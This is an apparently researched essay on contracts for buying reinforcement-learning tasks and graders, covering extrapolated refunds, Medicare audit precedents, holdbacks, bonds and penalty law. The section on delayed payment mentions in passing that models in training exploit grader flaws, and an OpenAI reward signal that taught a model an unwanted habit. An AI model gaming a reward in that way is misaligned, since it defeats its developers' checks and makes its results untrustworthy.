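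A buyer can use rewards as well as penalties. *Penalties, rewards, and inspection* (Starbird, 2001) models a supplier that chooses its batch size and quality to minimize its expected costs. The penalty or reward needed to get the quality the buyer wants depends on how the buyer inspects, and under sampling inspection either can replace the other. In the invented contract, the buyer could pay $1.2 million for the batch regardless of the result, plus a bonus of $826,000 if it passes the two-finding plan. An honest supplier with 1% defects would still receive about $2 million on average. A supplier that took shortcuts on everything would save $800,000 but lose the bonus, so it would gain nothing.

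### A refund for tasks that nobody opened

The buyer can also keep the batch and pay less for it. If the refund is extrapolated from the sample, the uninspected tasks are assumed to be as bad as the inspected ones. Each of the 40 inspected tasks represents 50 in the batch, so each defective task in the sample costs the supplier $50,000 instead of $1,000.

With a 1.4% chance of being caught, the supplier expects to repay $700 for a shortcut that saved it $400. If the buyer opened 10% of the tasks instead, the chance of a finding would rise to 7%, but each finding would stand for only ten tasks and cost $10,000. The expected repayment would still be $700. The audit rate cancels out, and what remains is

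expected repayment per shortcut = catch rate × price.

A refund of this kind can deter an opportunist without a separate penalty, which may make it easier to enforce where courts are suspicious of punitive clauses. But it only works if the catch rate is above 40%, because the shortcut saves 40% of the price. If inspectors recognised only 30% of shortcuts, the expected repayment would be $300, less than the $400 saved, and the supplier would profit from cheating however many tasks the inspectors opened.

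The refund also varies widely when the sample is small. With shortcuts in 200 of the 2,000 tasks, it averages $140,000, but its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about $81,000. The supplier has a 22% chance of repaying at most $50,000, less than the $80,000 it saved, and a 15% chance of repaying at least $250,000, more than the $200,000 the bad tasks cost the buyer. With 200 inspections, the average stays at $140,000 and the standard deviation falls to about $36,000.

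The supplier faces the same uncertainty when it makes honest mistakes. At a 1% defect rate, its average refund is $14,000, but it pays nothing about three quarters of the time and at least $50,000 the rest of the time. At 22%, the average refund is $308,000, nearly half its gross margin. The supplier would want a higher price, or a clause under which refunds start only above an agreed defect rate.

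The contract should fix the sample size, because the buyer has a reason to make it too small. The expected refund is the same for one inspection as for 400, and one inspection costs much less. Extrapolation also gives inspectors more reason to be harsh, because each extra finding in a sample of 40 saves the buyer $50,000. *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts* treats this as a game in which price rebates and warranty costs influence the buyer's inspections as well as the supplier's quality.

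The main weakness of a refund is that the buyer still has the bad tasks. If 200 tasks contain shortcuts, the inspectors will find about three and the rest will stay in the batch. By the higher estimate of computing costs, training on 200 worthless tasks wastes $480,000, far more than the $140,000 refund. Rejecting the batch before training avoids that loss. A sensible contract would therefore use refunds when the sample suggests a modest defect rate and rejection when it suggests a high one.

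### How Medicare allows for a small sample

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, has for decades calculated refunds by extrapolating from samples. CMS, the agency that runs it, can't check every bill, so it hires contractors to review samples of paid claims. *Medicare Contractors Were Not Consistent in How They Reviewed Extrapolated Overpayments* (2020), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes a provider with 64,000 groups of claims. A contractor sampled 30 of them, found that Medicare had overpaid by $4,700, and estimated that the provider owed at least $7 million.

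Scaling up the sample would have given about $10 million. The lower figure reflects a rule in CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) that the contractor should, in most cases, demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. If contractors repeated the audit many times, this limit would fall below the true overpayment about nine times in ten. The rule gives the provider the benefit of the doubt, and there is more doubt when the sample is smaller. If the lower limit exceeds what Medicare paid in total, the demand drops to that total.

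Private parties can agree on the same rule. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan, has written it into the manual for its own providers.

In the invented contract, the rule would protect honest suppliers well but do little to deter opportunists. If inspectors find one defect, the refund falls from $50,000 to the lower limit of about $5,300, calculated with an exact formula for counts. If they find three, it falls from $150,000 to about $56,000. An honest supplier with 1% defects would repay about $2,000 on average instead of $14,000. But a supplier with 10% shortcuts would repay about $56,000 on average instead of $140,000. Since the shortcuts saved it $80,000, it would still come out about $24,000 ahead.

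Cheating would remain profitable until roughly a quarter of the tasks in the batch contained shortcuts. Beyond that, the discount for uncertainty is too small to keep cheating profitable. If every task contained a shortcut, the lower limit would typically be about $1.2 million, well above the $800,000 saved. A larger sample also removes most of the problem. With 200 inspections, the supplier with shortcuts in 10% of its tasks would repay about $96,000 on average and lose money.

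Medicare has less need for the refund alone to deter providers from overbilling. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) restricts extrapolation mainly to providers with a sustained or high level of error, such as 50% or more in an earlier review, or whose errors continue after CMS has tried to educate them. At such rates, using the lower limit reduces the refund relatively little. Fraud can also bring criminal convictions and civil fines. A developer has no prosecutors, so if it adopts the lower limit, it should add another deterrent. The $28,600 penalty for a defective task without a genuine record of the agreed checks would be enough, provided the inspectors can tell when a record is missing or fake.

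### Disputes over the sample

An extrapolated refund gives the supplier a strong reason to dispute the statistics. A Medicare provider that disproves one finding in a sample gets a recalculated bill, but a provider that shows the sampling method was invalid may owe only the overpayment the contractor found in the sample. In the $7 million example, that would be $4,700.

Judge Edith Jones (2017), in *Maxmed Healthcare, Incorporated v. Thomas Price*, describes a six-year dispute over extrapolating from a sample. A contractor reviewed 40 of 130 claims from Maxmed, a home care company, and rejected 39. The rejected claims came to $264,585, from which the contractor extrapolated a demand for $773,967. Maxmed lost two appeals before an administrative judge threw out the extrapolation in a 106-page ruling. Medicare's appeals council reversed that ruling, and two federal courts agreed with the council.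 By the end, Maxmed no longer disputed that it owed more than $250,000 and was contesting only the extrapolation.

Maxmed complained, among other things, that the contractor had not recorded the random numbers used to draw the sample. The court upheld the demand because the contractor's statistician could reproduce the sample without them. Drawing the sample in public would avoid that argument.

Maxmed also objected that several sampled claims came from the same patient, so the claims were not independent. A supplier could raise a similar objection where many tasks share an environment. CMS answers that similarities between claims don't affect the randomness of the draw, and this is right as long as the buyer draws tasks one at a time. If the buyer instead saved effort by drawing two environments and checking 20 tasks in each, it would have a sample of two, and the usual formula would greatly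 overstate the estimate's precision.

The appeals council defended CMS's approach as one that "offsets precision in favor of lower recovery amounts". On this view, a small sample is acceptable because the lower limit already compensates the provider for the imprecision. CMS sets no minimum sample size, and a provider that challenges the method must show an actual error that affects the amount.

How to check the lower limit is still unsettled. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined ten cases in which reviewers had overturned $42 million of extrapolated demands. Of that, $41.5 million depended on a computer simulation that estimates how often the lower limit falls below the true overpayment. Only three of the eight reviewing contractors used the simulation or had recently decided to. In one case, it suggested that when error rates were high, the limit would fall below the true overpayment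 about 85% of the time instead of the intended 90%. The reviewer rejected the extrapolation, which cut the demand from $6 million to less than $220,000. CMS's 2023 rules acknowledge that contractors can't always guarantee 90% and treat the standard methods as generally appropriate.

A contract between two companies can avoid much of this by including the formula and a worked example. It can also require a fresh sample if an independent expert finds a serious error in the method used for the first, so that neither side profits from the error. CMS similarly allows its contractors to correct an error or start a new review after an appeal.

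A large repayment demand can itself endanger a small firm. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Home Health Company Sues Over Recoupment of Medicare Payments* reported on a Florida company that faced a demand for $34 million after a contractor denied 72 claims. The company alleges that the sampling was inaccurate. AGG's *OIG Weighs-In on the Review of Extrapolated Overpayments* points out that Medicare providers can put off repayment only during the first two levels of appeal, which can threaten their survival even if they eventually win. A task supplier with one large customer would be just as exposed, so the buyer should not collect a disputed refund until the expert has decided.

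Another dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients. CMS issued a rule for extrapolating the results of its audits of these insurers and expected it to recover about $4.7 billion over ten years, Healthcare Dive reports. On 25 September 2025, after 15 years of argument over extrapolation, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had not followed the required procedure, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). The government appealed in November, and Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* lists briefs in the case up to May 2026. The judge objected in particular that the rule applied back to 2018 and exposed insurers to costs they could not have foreseen. A developer that wants extrapolated refunds should put the method in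 the contract before the supplier sets its price.

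## Delayed payment, clawbacks and bonds

Training a model on the tasks tests them far more often than the inspectors do. At 64 attempts per task, one training run over the 2,000 tasks in the invented contract produces 128,000 rollouts, and if a grader has a flaw, the model may well exploit it in some of them. Researchers who read the high-scoring rollouts can then discover a fault that all 40 inspections missed. A buyer that still owes part of the price can keep that part as the penalty, while one that has already paid in full has to ask for its money back.

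A holdback is part of the price that the buyer keeps for a set period and releases if no serious fault appears. It is most useful against shortcuts that inspectors don't know how to recognise. Forty inspections almost always expose a supplier that takes a familiar shortcut on every task, but more inspections hardly help when each has almost no chance of catching the shortcut.

### What a holdback deters and what it costs

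Suppose the supplier finds a new shortcut that saves the same $400 per task, that no inspector recognises, and uses it on the whole batch. Suppose also that training exposes systematic shortcuts of this kind with probability 80% within six months. (That figure and the interest rates below are illustrative.) To deter the supplier, the buyer needs

holdback ≥ saving / chance of discovery within the period,

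which is $800,000 / 0.8, or $1 million. An honest supplier earns its gross margin of $660,000. A supplier that cheats makes $1.46 million if nobody notices and $460,000 if it loses the holdback, which also averages $660,000. So $1 million is the break-even point, and the buyer should keep slightly more. The supplier enjoys the saving now and loses the holdback only later, so if it borrows at 15% a year, the exact figure is $1.075 million.

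The same holdback also deters cheating on a smaller scale. Shortcuts on a tenth of the tasks would save the supplier $80,000, but they become unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 8%. A supplier that can lose the whole sum over a few honest mistakes will be reluctant to sign, however. The supplier should therefore forfeit the whole sum only for systematic shortcuts. For ordinary defects, the contract should deduct only refunds.

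If the supplier's capital costs 15% a year, waiting six months for $1 million costs it $75,000, or $37.50 per task, which the supplier will add to its price. The buyer recovers some of the increase by earning interest on the money during the delay. If it can earn 5% a year, it gains $25,000, so the delay costs the two firms $50,000 together, the same as 50 inspections.

The supplier also has to cover a $340,000 shortfall for six months, because honest work on the batch costs it $1.34 million and the buyer pays only $1 million on delivery. A buyer that insists on a holdback but refuses to pay more in return may cause the corner-cutting it wants to prevent. In ProFood World's *How Lead Levels in Cinnamon Point to Need for Accountability, Incentives*, supply chain researcher Christopher Tang said that suppliers often start cutting corners when their costs rise and customers reject any price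 increase.

### What manufacturers learned from adulterated goods

Research on delayed payment grew out of cases in which suppliers cheated quality tests. In 2007, companies recalled more than 150 brands of pet food because imported wheat gluten contained melamine, an industrial chemical. *Insight into China's Economically Motivated Adulteration Risk in Online Raw Agricultural Product Sales* (Liu and Tong, 2023) reports that melamine in Chinese infant formula made over 300,000 people ill and killed at least six in 2008. Farmers and milk collectors had added it to raise the milk's apparent protein content, and routine quality checks did not test for it.

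*Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares three ways for a manufacturer to respond when it can't fully monitor a supplier. Under deferred payment, the manufacturer pays after a set period, and only if customers have discovered no adulteration. Under inspection, it pays at once if the goods pass a test. It can also combine the two. The model allows inspections to be inaccurate and the two firms to pay different interest rates.

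Babich and Tang found that deferred payment, unlike inspection, can deter adulteration completely. One explanation, from the inspection game described earlier, is that a buyer that expects only good work has no reason to keep paying inspectors. They also found that combining the two mechanisms is redundant, because one of them alone always works just as well.

Whether deferred payment or inspection is better depends on the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy, the buyer's liability for adulterated products, the supplier's saving from adulteration, and the gap between the firms' interest rates relative to how quickly customers discover defects. Deferred payment is better when the supplier has little to gain from adulteration or the consequences are mild.

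The invented contract suggests why the stronger deterrent suits the weaker threat. If the shortcut saved $800 per task instead of $400, the holdback would have to be the whole $2 million and the interest would double to $150,000, while 40 inspections would still cost $40,000. A holdback also compensates the buyer only after the damage is done. By the higher estimate of computing costs, a single training run on 2,000 worthless tasks wastes $960,000, almost as much as the buyer would keep.

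Rui and Lai (2015), in *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk*, found instead that deferred payment and inspection can complement each other, but only under certain conditions. They got this result by letting the buyer choose how much to order and allowing for a general pattern of discovery over time. Production and Operations Management's *Research and Management Insights* (2015), the journal's own summary, adds that deferral generally does better when the buyer's market is small or its profit margin is low, and inspection does better otherwise.

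A holdback costs more with every task the buyer adds, but inspecting a sample of 40 costs the same for 2,000 tasks as for 20,000. This fits Rui and Lai's finding that a buyer using deferral generally orders less than it would if the supplier could not cheat, while a buyer using inspection orders at least as much.

The timing of discoveries affects how much to withhold and for how long. If discoveries come at a steady rate from delivery and reach 80% after six months, the cheapest effective holdback is the whole $2 million for just under two months, which costs about $48,000 in interest. Discoveries may instead start only after three months, because the tasks are waiting for a training run, and then come fast enough to reach 80% by the sixth month. In that case, withholding the whole price would take nearly four months and cost about $99,000, so it is cheaper to withhold about $1 million for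 six months. Rui and Lai likewise find that deferring either all or part of the payment can be best. An audit at delivery is also more useful when discoveries start late, because it provides evidence that the buyer would otherwise have to wait months for.

Liu and Tong point out that earlier models, including Babich and Tang's, take the chance of detection as given, although adulterators can influence it. A task supplier facing only a holdback would favour shortcuts that training rarely exposes, such as vague instructions that merely lower the pass rate. An inspector would notice many of these, which is another reason to use both holdbacks and inspection.

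Nikoofal and Guemues (2018), in *Quality at the Source or at the End?*, study a supplier that knows its own risk of failure better than the buyer does. They find cases in which a contract that rewards both effort and results is strictly better than one that rewards either alone. Rewarding effort works well when production and quality improvement are expensive for the supplier, while rewarding results works better when inspection is costly or the buyer already knows the supplier well. For a start-up with an unknown defect rate, this is a reason to tie some of the payment to logged checks of its graders and the rest to what training reveals.

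### Who holds the money

A holdback is one of several ways to keep money at risk after delivery. A clawback gives the buyer a right to recover money it has already paid. A warranty requires the supplier to replace faulty tasks free of charge. In escrow, a neutral third party holds the disputed part of the price. A performance bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay the buyer if the supplier breaks the contract.

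| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who must sue in a dispute | Who bears the financing cost | If the buyer invents a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback | Buyer | Supplier | Supplier, which raises its price | Buyer keeps the money unless the supplier wins |
| Clawback | Supplier | Buyer | Buyer, which pays everything on delivery | Supplier keeps the money unless the buyer wins |
| Warranty | Supplier | Buyer | Buyer | Supplier refuses, or does needless work |
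| Escrow | Third party | Whichever side wants the money released | Both | Money stays frozen until someone decides |
| Performance bond | Bank or insurer, which pays if called on | Supplier if the bond pays on demand; buyer if it requires proof | Supplier, through a fee and any deposit | An on-demand bond pays at once; the other kind pays nothing without proof |

A clawback avoids the $75,000 in interest, but the buyer has to get the money back from the supplier. If the buyer expects to recover it in only half the cases it discovers, the clawback must cover the full $2 million to match the deterrent effect of a $1 million holdback. A clawback is worth even less if the supplier has gone bankrupt. *Buying standard products in China*, a guide for importers, warns that a factory that has been paid in full won't care what an inspector finds. *Using social and economic incentives to discourage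 Chinese suppliers from product adulteration* (Tang and Babich, 2014) recommends making payment conditional on quality, partly because law enforcement in China was weak. A buyer that hasn't yet paid can withhold the money without going to court.

A warranty deters cheating only if the replacement tasks are good. Each task costs the supplier $670 to make honestly and $270 with the shortcut. If a supplier that is caught has to redo all 2,000 tasks properly, the expected cost of cheating is 80% of $1.34 million, or about $1.07 million, which is more than the $800,000 it saves. If it can replace bad tasks with equally bad ones, the expected cost falls to $432,000 and cheating is profitable. The buyer therefore has to audit the replacements as well. A warranty that covers only the individual tasks the buyer has found to be faulty is even weaker, because the buyer will never return most of the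 other faulty tasks.

Escrow protects the supplier from a buyer that refuses to pay. But the supplier still waits for its money, and the buyer cannot use it in the meantime, so the combined cost rises from $50,000 to $75,000 unless the account pays interest.

A bond can be much cheaper for the supplier than a holdback. At an illustrative fee of 2% a year, $1 million of cover for six months costs $10,000. The bond still deters the supplier because the bank or insurer will demand repayment after paying a claim. For the same reason, the bank may ask a young firm with few assets to deposit much of the $1 million as security, which leaves the supplier no better off than with a holdback.

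### How long the window should be

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, analyse when to pay someone whose work can be judged only gradually, such as a loan officer whose loans may default years later. Waiting gives the employer better information, but the worker is impatient and wants compensation for the delay. The 2019 working-paper version shows that if the worker is risk-neutral and can't end up owing money, the best contract needs at most two payment dates. When there are two, the early payment mainly makes the job worth taking and the late one provides the incentive. Paying $1 million on acceptance and $1 million after six months has the same structure.

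In that model, the wait should be shorter when the worker has better alternatives or less to gain from shirking. Better monitoring can reduce the gain from shirking, so a buyer with good inspectors can release the money sooner. If suppliers are risk-averse, the buyer should spread the payments over more dates.

Long windows are expensive. Suppose waiting 18 months instead of six would raise the chance of discovery from 80% to 90%. The holdback could fall to about $889,000, but the interest would rise from $75,000 to $200,000. If nobody could discover a fault in the first six months, and it had a 50% chance of appearing within 18, the buyer would need to hold back $1.6 million. The interest would then be $360,000, more than half the supplier's gross margin.

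Some faults take that long to appear. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for future models, so a stronger model may find a loophole that today's model can't. Barber and Denain heard that developers may keep some tasks with a 0% pass rate because those tasks can become learnable after more training. Until then, developers can't easily tell an impossible task from a hard one.

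Even after a fault appears, finding its cause can take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first clearly noticed in November 2025 that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit seemed harmless at the time. OpenAI traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality only after GPT-5.4, when goblins had become even more common. It retired that personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI had designed this reward itself and had all the records. If an outside supplier had sold it the grader, a six-month window starting at delivery could easily have closed before OpenAI identified the grader as the cause.

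Clawbacks and warranties are cheap, so it makes sense to use them for late faults. The buyer could hold back cash for six months, when it is likely to discover most faults, and have a clawback or warranty for a further year or two. If the supplier delivers one batch a quarter, the contract could also let the buyer deduct a late refund from the money it is holding for newer batches. With a six-month holdback on each batch, the buyer would usually be holding $2 million. The window for each batch should open at delivery, or on a fixed date soon after, because a buyer could otherwise postpone payment by leaving the tasks unused.

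### Tracing a fault to one supplier

A developer may train one model on tasks from a dozen suppliers, and if the model learns to cheat, each supplier can blame the others. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for one product, ChatGPT Agent.

In its goblin investigation, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not, and checked which reward signals scored the first group higher. The "nerdy" reward did so in 76.2% of the datasets. A buyer could narrow the search by running the same comparison on every supplier's graders, provided it stores the supplier, the task and the grader version with each rollout. Looking only at where the finished model misbehaves would be less reliable, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the nerdy character, yet goblins also became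 more common when it was not.

This kind of comparison gives the buyer something to investigate, but it is weak grounds for keeping $1 million. Several suppliers' graders may have rewarded the same trick, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The contract can avoid this problem by making payment depend on the delivered files instead of the model's later behaviour. When a rollout looks suspicious, the buyer runs the model's submitted answer through the supplier's original grader and shows that the grader passes work it should fail. The digital fingerprint recorded at delivery proves that the grader hasn't changed since then. The supplier can repeat this test itself, which it can't do when a customer only says that the supplier's tasks failed in training.

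If the buyer can attribute only half the shortcuts it discovers, the chance that a cheating supplier loses its holdback falls from 80% to 40%, and deterring that supplier takes the full $2 million. Payment terms and record-keeping can therefore partly replace each other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *The Impact of Government Inspections on Farms' Adulteration Behaviors*, cite a 2012 model by Resende-Filho and Hurley in which the same is true for food.

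Yang and colleagues also show why a buyer should be able to trace all its suppliers, not just some. In the Chinese food markets they study, the government can punish a farm only if records link it to the product. Otherwise, it punishes the vendor. In about 44,000 sampling records, 13.4% of traceable products failed, compared with 6.4% of the others. The products may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that traceability encourages cheating. In their model, though, a traceable farm may adulterate to keep up with a rival, and higher penalties can sometimes make this more likely. An honest task supplier would face similar pressure if competitors could undercut it with faulty work that nobody could trace to them.

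The supplier that signed the contract may not have caused the fault. When Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, suspicion quickly fell on Lee Der, which made them, but the lead in the paint had come from Lee Der's paint supplier. A buyer of tasks can hold the supplier responsible for faults caused by its subcontractors and leave it to recover the money from them.

### When the buyer invents defects

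While $1 million remains unpaid, the buyer can profit by falsely declaring a defect. If honest suppliers lost their holdback 10% of the time, good work would lower the chance of losing it by only 70 percentage points instead of 80, so the holdback would have to rise to about $1.14 million to keep the same incentive. An honest supplier would then lose an average of $114,000, more than it pays in interest. A supplier that expected to lose the money whatever it did would have no reason to do good work.

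Data firms already have disputes with their own workers over withheld pay. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* reports that five people had their accounts suspended without warning. Handshake AI cited breaches of contract, including discrepancies in the workers' credentials and work done from outside the United States. The report doesn't establish who was right, but the workers had to complain because the company already had the money.

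A contract can make false claims by the buyer harder by releasing the holdback automatically on a fixed date unless the buyer has submitted a test the supplier can repeat. The final answer and the delivered grader are usually enough to repeat the test, so the buyer needn't reveal its unreleased model's reasoning. If the supplier disputes the result, the independent expert decides, and the buyer still pays the undisputed money on time.

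The contract can also charge the buyer for each claim the expert rejects. If the expert would wrongly uphold 5% of invented claims, each invented claim is worth $50,000 to the buyer on average, and a charge of about $53,000 per rejected claim removes the profit. If the expert would uphold 20%, the charge has to be $250,000. A charge that large may discourage the buyer from bringing genuine but uncertain claims, so a more reliable expert is better than a larger charge.

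Alternatively, the contract could let the buyer keep only enough of a forfeited holdback to cover its documented losses, such as wasted computing and the cost of the investigation, and send the rest to charity. The supplier loses the same amount either way, so the deterrent is equally strong, but the buyer gains little from a false claim.

None of this helps a supplier that is afraid to object. A start-up with one to three customers may accept a false claim to avoid losing its next order. Escrow would be safer for it, because the buyer must prove its claim to the expert before the money is released, even if the supplier says nothing. The extra $25,000 in financing costs is small compared with the $1 million at stake.

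## What limits the size of a penalty

In theory, a large enough penalty makes up for almost any shortage of inspectors, and a buyer and supplier can write any sum into their contract. But the buyer may be unable to collect it, because the supplier may not have the money or a court may refuse to enforce the clause. Large penalties also scare off honest firms and give dishonest ones a reason to hide their shortcuts better.

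### A supplier can lose only what it has

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. A liability of $100,000 deters that person no more than one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than $30,000.

In Shavell's model, people who might cause harm choose how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care minimises

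cost of care + probability of an accident × loss.

A risk-neutral person whose assets are smaller than the loss instead minimises the cost of care plus the probability of the loss times those assets. Among such people, those with very few assets take no care, and the rest take more care the more they own.

Suppose a start-up takes shortcuts on all 2,000 tasks in the invented contract and passes the $800,000 it saves to its founders. When the buyer demands a penalty of $800,000, the company has only $500,000 left. It pays that and closes, and the founders are $300,000 better off than if they had worked honestly. Courts can reverse some payments that put money out of creditors' reach, but only if someone sues. Raising the penalty to $8 million wouldn't help, because the company would still have only $500,000 to pay it with. More inspections wouldn't help either, because discovery is already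 almost certain.

Charging the penalty by the task doesn't solve the problem either. At $28,600 each, 18 findings exceed the start-up's assets, and inspectors can expect 28 if it takes shortcuts on every task. The start-up would gain only about $6,000 on average from shortcuts on half the tasks, but $300,000 from shortcuts on all of them. A supplier with few assets is therefore most tempted to take shortcuts on every task.

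The simplest remedy is a smaller order. If the start-up stands to lose $500,000, it gains nothing by cheating on every task in a batch of up to 1,250, because that would save it at most $500,000. For a larger order, the buyer can hold back part of the price or ask for a bond.

Whether the start-up makes checks also depends on the liability rule. Suppose faulty tasks would cost the buyer $1.5 million with probability 50%, and $200,000 spent on checks would cut that probability to 30%. The checks are worth making because they prevent an average loss of $300,000. If the start-up has to pay for any fault, however, the checks save it only 20% of the $500,000 it could lose, or $100,000, so it skips them. If it owes nothing once it has made the checks, they save it 50% of $500,000, or $250,000, so it makes them. Shavell proves more generally that people with limited assets take proper care over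 a wider range of wealth when care frees them from liability. This is another reason to charge the $28,600 penalty only for defects that lack a genuine record of an agreed check.

Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. If the start-up bought $800,000 of cover, three eighths of the premium would go towards liability it could never have paid anyway. The buyer can insist on insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring it tends to improve care only when insurers can observe that care, and weakens the incentive to be careful when they cannot. An insurer that could read the logs of a supplier's checks might charge careful firms less. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance is more useful against carelessness than against opportunism.

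A buyer could also refuse to deal with any supplier that has less than, say, $800,000 in assets. A start-up that has just raised $40 million would easily qualify, but the rule might exclude a small firm that builds excellent graders. Shavell warns that minimum asset requirements can keep out people whose activity is worthwhile. Meeting the minimum at signing also does little to ensure that a firm can pay a penalty later, since it can spend its money or pledge its assets to a lender in the meantime. If a supplier belongs to a richer company, a guarantee from the parent is better protection.

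### When the supplier no longer exists

Sama, a San Francisco company that labelled data and moderated content for Meta and OpenAI, mostly through workers in Nairobi, shows how quickly a supplier can disappear. On 16 April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The contract was one of Sama's largest in the city, and allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* adds that Sama tried and failed to extend it. Less than seven months later, Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

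Sama attributed the liquidation to lawsuits, and the ones reported in Kenya concerned its treatment of workers. In one, 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The lost contract may have contributed to the liquidation, but no report attributes it to defective data or to a customer's penalties. Sama also sold labelling and moderation, not RL environments. Its case is therefore evidence that a well-known data supplier can fail within months, but it doesn't show that audit penalties would ruin one.

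A buyer with a two-year clawback against such a company would have to claim alongside its other creditors and might recover little. Workers face a similar difficulty. A week after news of the liquidation, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported the argument of the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, that outsourcing leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor.

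Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish wrongdoers who escape liability from those who are caught but can't pay. Raising the penalty can compensate for escapes. If a fifth of suppliers closed and vanished before the buyer could make a claim, the chance that a supplier pays the penalty for a given shortcut would fall from 1.4% to 1.12%, and the penalty would have to rise from $28,600 to about $35,700. But the higher penalty works only if the surviving suppliers can afford it. If they can't, the buyer needs money it already controls, such as a holdback.

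### What courts will enforce

A rich supplier may still not have to pay an agreed penalty, because American and English courts refuse to enforce some such penalties, even in contracts between companies.

In the United States, the main distinction is between liquidated damages, which are a reasonable advance estimate of the loss from a breach, and a penalty, which courts will not enforce. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, sets out the test in section 356. The sum must be reasonable in light of the loss that the parties anticipated or that actually occurred, and of how difficult the loss is to prove. Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, uses almost the same test. (Lawyers could argue about whether RL tasks are goods, but the answer would seldom affect the result.)

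A penalty of 29 times the price, or $28,600, clearly risks failing this test because it is more than eight times the $3,400 that a worthless task might cost the buyer. The buyer could reply that 98.6% of shortcuts go unpunished, so the penalty for each one it catches has to make up for the rest. That is sound economics, but judges normally compare the penalty with the loss from the breach before them. The $243,000 penalty would be even harder to defend.

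English law is more permissive. Until 2015, courts generally asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court asked instead whether the clause imposes a burden out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The court upheld a clause under which the seller of a stake in an advertising group would lose up to $44 million in later instalments if he broke his agreement not to compete with the group. In a case it decided at the same time, it also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying two hours' free parking, because the car park operator had a legitimate interest in discouraging overstays even though it had lost nothing directly.

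A developer could argue on this basis that it has a legitimate interest in honest work on the 1,960 tasks it never opens. The argument would be strongest in a negotiated contract between two companies with good lawyers, since the court presumed that such parties can judge what is reasonable. It is uncertain whether the argument would support 29 times the price. An $800,000 penalty for any finding would be more vulnerable, because it charges the same for one bad task as for 2,000. English judges have long treated a single lump sum for both trivial and serious breaches as a sign of an unenforceable penalty.

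If a court strikes out the clause, the buyer can still sue for its proven loss. At $3,400 per task, a shortcut that saves the supplier $400 would then have an expected cost to the supplier of about $48, before counting the buyer's legal fees.

### Prices instead of fines

Much of the legal risk comes from tying the penalty to a single task. Each inspected task represents 50 in the batch, so one finding may indicate losses of up to $170,000. A penalty of $28,600 per finding is therefore much easier to defend if the contract defines it as an estimate of losses across the whole delivery, rather than as a charge for the one task inspected.

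The buyer can go further and write the extrapolated refund as a price of $1,000 for each sound task, with the number of sound tasks estimated from the sample. English law gives this wording extra protection because its rule against penalties applies only to what a party owes for breaking the contract, not to the price. Two of the leading judges in *Cavendish* treated the lost instalments as a price adjustment. But courts look at how a clause works as well as what it is called, so a $28,600 fine relabelled as a discount may still fail.

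The same reasoning applies to a holdback. The contract should describe the last $1 million as an instalment that the supplier earns if no systematic shortcut appears within six months, and it should define "systematic shortcut". If all 2,000 tasks are worthless, the buyer loses nearly $3 million by the end of its first training run, so keeping $1 million is modest by comparison. But the clause would look like punishment again if the buyer could keep the money because of a single bad grader.

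Suppliers also negotiate caps on their liability. Commercial software contracts often cap each side's liability at one year's fees and exclude indirect losses. A cap has the same effect on incentives as a lack of assets. If the invented contract capped damages at its $2 million price, an opportunist that expected 28 penalties of $28,600 would still expect to pay the full $800,000. If each penalty were $243,000, the ninth would reach the cap, and the supplier would pay nothing for later findings. A $500,000 cap would leave the buyer in the same position with a supplier that had billions as with the start-up that had only $500,000.

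Excluding indirect losses can be just as damaging, because the supplier may argue that wasted computing is an indirect loss. A buyer that wants to recover the cost of that computing should list it in the contract as a direct loss, and should also state that refunds and withheld instalments do not count towards the cap. English law does not allow a firm to exclude liability for its own fraud, and many American states have similar rules for deliberate wrongdoing, but the buyer must prove intent to benefit from these exceptions.

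Legislatures can impose punishments that courts would refuse to enforce in a contract between companies. Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was about $14,300 to $28,600. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government does not have to prove intent to defraud.

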